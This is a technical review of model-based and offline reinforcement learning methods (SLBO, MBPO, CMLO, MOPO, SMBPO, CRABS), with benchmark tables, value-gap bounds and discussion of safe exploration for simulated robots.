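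| Method | Ant | Half Cheetah | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLBO | 728 ± 123 | 1,098 ± 166 | 41.6 ± 18.4 | −1,278 ± 428 |
| ME-TRPO | 282 ± 18 | 2,284 ± 900 | 30.1 ± 9.7 | −1,609 ± 658 |
| MB-MPO | 706 ± 147 | 3,639 ± 1,186 | 85.0 ± 98.9 | −1,546 ± 217 |
| PETS | 1,852 ± 141 | 2,795 ± 880 | 22.1 ± 25.2 | 260 ± 537 |
| STEVE | 552 ± 190 | 7,965 ± 1,719 | 149 ± 81 | −26 ± 328 |
| POMBU | 2,010 ± 91 | 3,672 ± 8 | 144.4 ± 22.6 | −565 ± 129 |

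MB-MPO uses meta-learning to try to make the policy robust to model errors. PETS plans actions in an ensemble without training a policy, and STEVE uses short simulations to improve value estimates. SLBO came third of six on Ant, fourth on Swimmer and Walker2d, and last on Half Cheetah, where STEVE scored seven times as much.

These figures do not contradict the original ones. Luo and colleagues report 3,950 on Half Cheetah and 3,650 on Walker, but they used shorter episodes in modified tasks, and their main experiments gave SLBO five times as many real samples. The table does show that SLBO's lead did not carry over to long episodes with little data. A likely reason is that SLBO simulates episodes from their starting states, so the model's errors can build up over hundreds of steps.

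### MBPO and short simulations

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) removed this weakness in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), picks a state that the robot has actually visited, simulates only a few steps from there, and repeats this many times. The policy still gets plenty of simulated data, but each simulation is too short to drift far from reality.

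Janner and colleagues also started from a guarantee. For rewards of size at most 1, they bound how far the predicted value of a policy can exceed its real value by

2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4ε_π/(1 − γ).

Here ε_m is the model's error on the states of the policy that collected the data, and ε_π is the largest difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, the bound is 400 even for an exact model, although no value can exceed 100.

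They then derived a version of the bound for simulations of k steps that start from states of the old policy. Each additional simulated step tightens the bound because the simulation follows the new policy for longer, but also loosens it because the model may be wrong. Up to a common factor, the tightening is at most ε_π and the loosening is ε_m + 2ε_π, since they assumed that the model gets worse as the policy moves away from the data it was trained on. The loosening is always larger, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

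The recommendation changes if the learner knows the model's error on the new policy's own states, ε_m′. Each step then adds an error of only ε_m′, and going from k to k + 1 steps helps as long as ε_m′ < γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99 and a model error half as large as ε_π, the best length is 69 steps. Janner and colleagues found in experiments that the error grows more slowly as the policy changes when the model is trained on more data. This finding supports some use of the model, but it relies on an empirical estimate instead of a proven worst case. MBPO as they ran it does not limit how far the policy moves, so it has no guarantee of monotone improvement either.

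The algorithm differs from SLBO in other ways. It uses an ensemble whose members each predict a probability distribution over next states, and it picks a member at random for every simulated step. It also learns the reward function and trains the policy with SAC. On standard tasks with 1,000-step episodes, it learned faster than SLBO and the other model-based baselines. On Ant, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after three million.

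MBPO changed so much at once that this result does not show which change mattered most, but tests on Hopper, a one-legged robot, give some indication. Lengthening the simulations from one step to 15 during training worked best, though single-step simulations kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the policy could not learn effectively. SAC with as many policy updates as MBPO but no model improved only slightly over ordinary SAC, so the simulated data itself made a difference.

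With short simulations, the policy hardly exploited the model. On Hopper, predicted and real returns were closely correlated, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate the real return. Short simulations seem to give the policy too little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. SLBO instead trains the policy on long simulations and relies on changing the model often enough to limit exploitation.

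### When to refit the model

SLBO refits its model every 10,000 real steps, regardless of what those steps contain. Constrained Model-shift Lower-bound Optimization (CMLO), an algorithm by Ji and colleagues, instead collects data until the product of two numbers passes a threshold, then refits. One number measures how much the new data has enlarged the region of states the robot has visited, and the other is the model's average error on the new data. CMLO therefore delays refitting if the robot finds nothing new or the model already predicts the new data well.

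The rest of CMLO resembles MBPO, with an ensemble, short simulations and SAC. CMLO learned faster and reached higher returns than the model-based baselines, including SLBO and MBPO, over seven random seeds on six tasks with 1,000-step episodes. When Ji and colleagues made it refit every 250 steps instead, its performance fell to about the level of the other model-based methods, so the timing explains much of the gain. The timing rule also helped when they replaced SAC with TRPO, the optimizer in SLBO.

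CMLO also departs from its theory, because the guarantee assumes a limit on model change that the product of the two numbers only roughly approximates. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs some tuning for each environment. *How to Fine-tune the Model* (2023) criticizes the fixed threshold and instead combines the model's error and the size of its change in a single objective.

SLBO's scores are now mainly of historical interest, while later work continues to build on MBPO. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) keeps MBPO's short simulations but adapts them to estimates of where the model is reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still covers MBPO. In the practical versions it describes, the policy trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, often with 5 to 20 simulated for each real one, and the real transitions serve as a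 check on the model's bias. SLBO's policy updates lacked this check because they used only simulated data.

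## What Ma's offline and safe reinforcement learning took from this work

Ma and several co-authors later used learned models in two settings where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of recorded transitions and takes no further steps in the real environment. In safe reinforcement learning, the learner acts in the real environment but must avoid certain states even while learning. The offline work reuses the telescoping lemma from the 2018 paper, while the safe work draws much less on that paper.

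### MOPO: a penalty for uncertain predictions

Unlike SLBO, which collected new real samples in every round, an offline learner can't use new data to correct its model's errors. *MOPO* (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization; Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Ma and Chelsea Finn jointly supervised the work.

Yu and colleagues adapt the 2018 lemma to the form that uses the real value function and averages over the states visited in the model. In the proof, the hybrid rollouts now start in the model and switch to reality. The one-step error becomes

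G*(s, a) = E[V(ŝ′; π, M*)] − E[V(s′; π, M*)],

and the gap between predicted and real value is

V(π, M̂) − V(π, M*) = κ · E[G*(S, A)],

where S and A now come from the model. The learner can simulate as many of these states and actions as it likes, so it needs no new real samples.

Since the learner can't compute G*, Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The size of G* is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between M̂(s, a) and M*(s, a), which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. (If rewards can also be negative, the limit needs a factor of 2 that the paper omits.) Suppose the learner has an error estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than this distance. It can then train the policy in the model with the penalized reward

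r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ).

Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along simulated trajectories of π, and let Ṽ(π) be the policy's value in the model with the penalized reward. The lemma gives

V(π, M*) ≥ V(π, M̂) − λε(π) = Ṽ(π),

so no policy can do worse in reality than its penalized value.

In the two-state example, the model is off by 0.05 in "up" and no state is worth more than 10, so the one-step error is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Discounting this by one step gives a penalty of 0.45, which lowers the reward in "up" from 1 to 0.55. The penalized value of "up" is 0.55/0.145 ≈ 3.79, below its real value of 5.26. The alternative that gives a reward of 0.6 forever keeps its value of 6, so the learner now chooses correctly. But if the alternative gave only 0.4, it would be worth 4, and the learner would still prefer it to "up" even though "up" is really worth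 more.

Theorem 4.4 compares the policy π̂ that maximizes Ṽ with any other policy π:

V(π̂, M*) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π) = V(π, M̂) − λε(π) ≥ V(π, M*) − 2λε(π).

The first step is the lower bound, the second holds because π̂ is the maximizer, and the last uses the lemma in the other direction. If π is the policy that collected the data, ε(π) should be small, since the model has learned from that policy's transitions, so π̂ should do about as well as π or better. If π is the optimal policy, how far π̂ can fall short depends on how accurate the model is along π's trajectories.

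This proof resembles the 2018 one, but it needs neither realizability nor a limit δ on how far the policy can move. The difficulty is now finding a u that bounds the model's error at every state and action, including those far from the data. The 2018 bounds had a similar problem because they used a maximum over all states.

MOPO as implemented has no such u. It trains an ensemble in which each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, and it uses the width of the widest distribution as its error estimate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees, and they tune λ by hand. The λ from the theory would be useless in their main experiments, where the simulated robots move deterministically. The total variation distance between a single point and a Gaussian is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty would be 99 per step, while the reward is at most 1.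 A version of the theory based on distances between states avoids this problem, but it requires a Lipschitz condition that Yu and colleagues consider generally impossible to verify. The rest of the algorithm follows MBPO.

### Where the penalty helped

The main tests used D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "mixed" data from all stages of training until the policy reached a set level. The "medium-expert" data combine a fully trained policy with a weaker one. Each cell gives MOPO's score, then the best score among the other methods. The other methods were MBPO without a penalty, SAC, behaviour cloning (which imitates the recorded actions), and BEAR and BRAC-v, two model-free methods that keep the policy close to the data.

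| Data | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.4 / 30.7 (MBPO) | 11.7 / 12.0 (BRAC-v) | 13.6 / 9.8 (cloning) |
| Medium | 42.3 / 45.5 (BRAC-v) | 28.0 / 47.6 (BEAR) | 17.8 / 81.3 (BRAC-v) |
| Mixed | 53.1 / 47.3 (MBPO) | 67.5 / 49.8 (MBPO) | 39.0 / 25.3 (BEAR) |
| Medium-expert | 63.3 / 51.7 (BEAR) | 23.7 / 111.9 (cloning) | 44.6 / 66.6 (BRAC-v) |

MOPO came first on six of the twelve datasets, including all three mixed ones. It lost on all the medium datasets, by a wide margin on Walker2d. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in those datasets are too uniform for a model to generalize from. They write that MOPO was strongest on most of the medium-expert datasets, but in their table it was strongest on only one of the three. On medium-expert Hopper, MBPO without the penalty scored 56.0, more than twice MOPO's score.

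The stronger evidence comes from tasks that force the policy to leave the data. In one, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a Half Cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, while the best recorded episode earned 1,809 and the best model-free method 1,070. Without the penalty, MOPO's average return fell to −981, and returns varied enormously between seeds. On the mixed Half Cheetah data, by contrast, removing the penalty made no difference. MOPO also trained an Ant that had only run straight ahead to run at 30 degrees. It nearly matched the best recorded episode at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

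The improvised error estimate worked surprisingly well. Yu and colleagues compared it with a penalty based on the model's true prediction error, which a real learner could not know. Using the true error raised the return from 6,406 to 6,984 on the mixed Half Cheetah data but lowered it slightly on the jumping task.

### Later uses of the lemma and the penalty

Other researchers have applied the lemma to new offline problems. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) restates MOPO's version as a basis for learning when to take patients off circulatory support. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) generalizes it to models that also learn the reward. The lemma doesn't require either of the two dynamics to be a learned model, so *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics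 Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to data from one environment and a policy meant for another. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same and calls the lemma a cornerstone of its analysis, but credits it to a 2023 paper rather than the 2018 original.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SeMOPO*, credit Luo and colleagues and extend the lemma to video data with moving backgrounds. An ordinary penalty works poorly on such data because it also counts the model's uncertainty about the background. They separate what the learner can influence from what it can't, and penalize only uncertainty about the former. On a walking task with randomly collected data, their method had a normalized score of 0.77, compared with 0.27 for the best earlier model-based method.

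The penalty r − λu is now standard enough for *Deep Reinforcement Learning* to present it as a generic formula. Much of the later work is about finding a better u. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning with Implicitly Differentiable Adaptive Weighting* (2026) lists methods that use nearest neighbours, counts of recorded states and actions, or inconsistencies in the value estimates. It also lists COMBO and RAMBO, which lower the values of simulated data instead of estimating uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the best D4RL results in its comparison, ahead of MOPO, with a penalty based on a different type of model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the penalty to diffusion models, which require too much computation to train as an ensemble.

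An ensemble may not be necessary. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) kept MOPO's policy training but replaced its ensemble with a single model that predicts the entries of the next state one after another. The single model did better than the ensemble on D4RL, which they attribute to more reliable estimates of its own error.

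Someone still has to choose λ, however good u is. In tests with a four-legged robot, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) found that a larger λ brought the learned model's predicted rewards closer to those in a physics simulator, but also lowered the predicted rewards.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether a penalty is needed. Suppose the data cover only one of two options, which gives an average reward of 0.5. A large enough penalty makes the learner always choose that option, even if the other is better. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, instead trains a policy with memory to do well on average over an ensemble of plausible models. When deployed, such a policy briefly tries the unknown option and keeps whichever turns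 out better.

NEUBAY also uses much longer simulations than MBPO, typically 64 to 512 steps, and stops early where the ensemble's predictions differ too much. A value estimate adds the simulated rewards to the estimated value of the last simulated state, and without a penalty that last estimate tends to be far too high. Longer simulations reduce its weight, which at γ = 0.99 is 95 per cent after 5 steps but only 8 per cent after 256. Over 33 datasets, NEUBAY did about as well as the leading penalty-based methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best on poor data, where the penalty rules out the most. But trying the unknown option is acceptable only if a bad outcome does no serious harm.

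### SMBPO: avoiding states with no way back

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a penalty to keep the learner out of unsafe states, which an engineer specifies, such as those in which a robot has fallen over. The learner must also avoid irrecoverable states, which are not unsafe themselves but lead to an unsafe state whatever the learner does. A car heading for a pedestrian is in such a state once it is too close to brake in time. The engineer can't list these states without knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H steps.

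They then change the problem so that an unsafe state lasts forever and costs C at every step. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the cost sets in, whereas a safe action allows the learner to earn at least the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action is therefore worth more whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards from 0 to 1, the penalty C must exceed 0.106. This small penalty is enough because the learner receives it at every step forever, for a discounted total of 10.6. The proof leaves out the step that leads into the irrecoverable state, and counting it raises the threshold to 0.117. The threshold grows exponentially with H and reaches about 151 at H = 500, so the method suits dangers the learner can foresee a short time ahead.

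This argument assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues require a calibrated model, which outputs a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The learner values each action by its reward plus the discounted value of the worst state in the set. These worst-case values never exceed the true ones, so an unsafe action has a worst-case value below r_min/(1 − γ). If at least one action in the current state reaches that threshold, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches the threshold, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

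The algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), adds the cost C to MBPO and simulates ten steps ahead. It approximates the set of next states with the predictions of an ensemble, but it averages over the models where the theorem takes the worst case, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, probably because the worst case made the learner too cautious to explore.

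They tested SMBPO on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, which must not fall over, and on a Half Cheetah whose head must not touch the ground. Over five seeds per task, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than four model-free safe methods, with far fewer violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but violated the safety conditions more often. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

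The 2018 paper plays almost no part in Thomas and colleagues' work. They cite it alongside Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma as a general reason to expect an accurate model to predict values well, and their proofs don't use the telescoping lemma.

### CRABS: a region the policy cannot leave

Some violations are too many when each one breaks a robot. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim for none at all, even during training. Their algorithm, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing. It learns a function of the state, called a barrier certificate, that marks out a region by being zero or positive inside it. The certificate must meet three conditions:

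- The starting state lies inside the region.
- Every unsafe state lies outside it.
- From any state inside, the policy's action leads only to states inside, for every next state that the calibrated model considers possible.

It follows by induction that the policy never leaves the region and so never reaches an unsafe state. Luo and Ma write the certificate in a form that automatically satisfies the conditions on starting and unsafe states, so training only has to establish the remaining condition. The algorithm searches the region for states from which the policy might escape and adjusts the certificate at the worst of them.

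CRABS then repeats four steps:

1. It explores with a noisy version of the policy. If none of the proposed actions is sure to stay inside the region according to the model, it uses the certified policy's action.
2. It refits an ensemble of models to all the data so far.
3. It trains a new certificate for the current policy, with an extra term that discourages shrinking the region.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy certified.

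As the data accumulate, the models agree about more states, and the region can grow.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with two to four state dimensions. In Upright, the learner keeps a pendulum vertical. In Tilt, it holds the pendulum at the largest angle it can balance, about 24 degrees, where the pendulum can easily overshoot and fall. In Move, it pushes a cart far to one side while keeping a pole on the cart within 11 degrees of vertical. In Swing, it swings the pole as widely as possible without letting it drop to horizontal.

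CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task and earned reasonable rewards on all of them. SAC earned more on Move and Swing, but like the other methods it had many violations. Even on the pendulum, earlier safe methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories, and two of them failed to learn Swing. A version of CRABS with a handcrafted certificate earned little and had many violations, so learning the certificate was essential.

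Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee. The ensemble's predictions only roughly approximate a calibrated model, and the search for escape routes may miss some. They leave larger systems as an open question because their models became less accurate and less well calibrated as the number of dimensions grew, even on states like those in the training data. CRABS and the 2018 work mainly share two authors and the use of a learned model. CRABS cites the earlier paper only as one of several that reduced the number of real samples, and its safety argument comes from control theory.

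### Safe exploration since then

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. SMBPO as it was run uses soft constraints, since it only penalizes danger. CRABS is closer to the probabilistic methods, which restrict actions using a model learned from data. A hard guarantee requires a model known in advance to cover everything the real system might do.

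*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) says that calibration is still a very common assumption and that a neural network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that safe exploration is almost impossible without any knowledge of the dynamics. CRABS avoids this problem by starting from a safe policy and relying on its ensemble to extrapolate a little beyond the data. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that safe model-based methods generally need a rough model and an initial safe region with a backup controller, and that their guarantees hold only with high probability.

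Accurate predictions are not enough for safety either, because a robot can still cause harm if it loses track of an obstacle or reacts too late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that uses MOPO as its representative defence against errors in learned dynamics.

Recent methods are designed to be cautious without solving the full worst-case problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples several plausible models and requires the policy to be safe in each. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy, as CRABS does, and suggests obtaining it from recorded data with a penalty like MOPO's.
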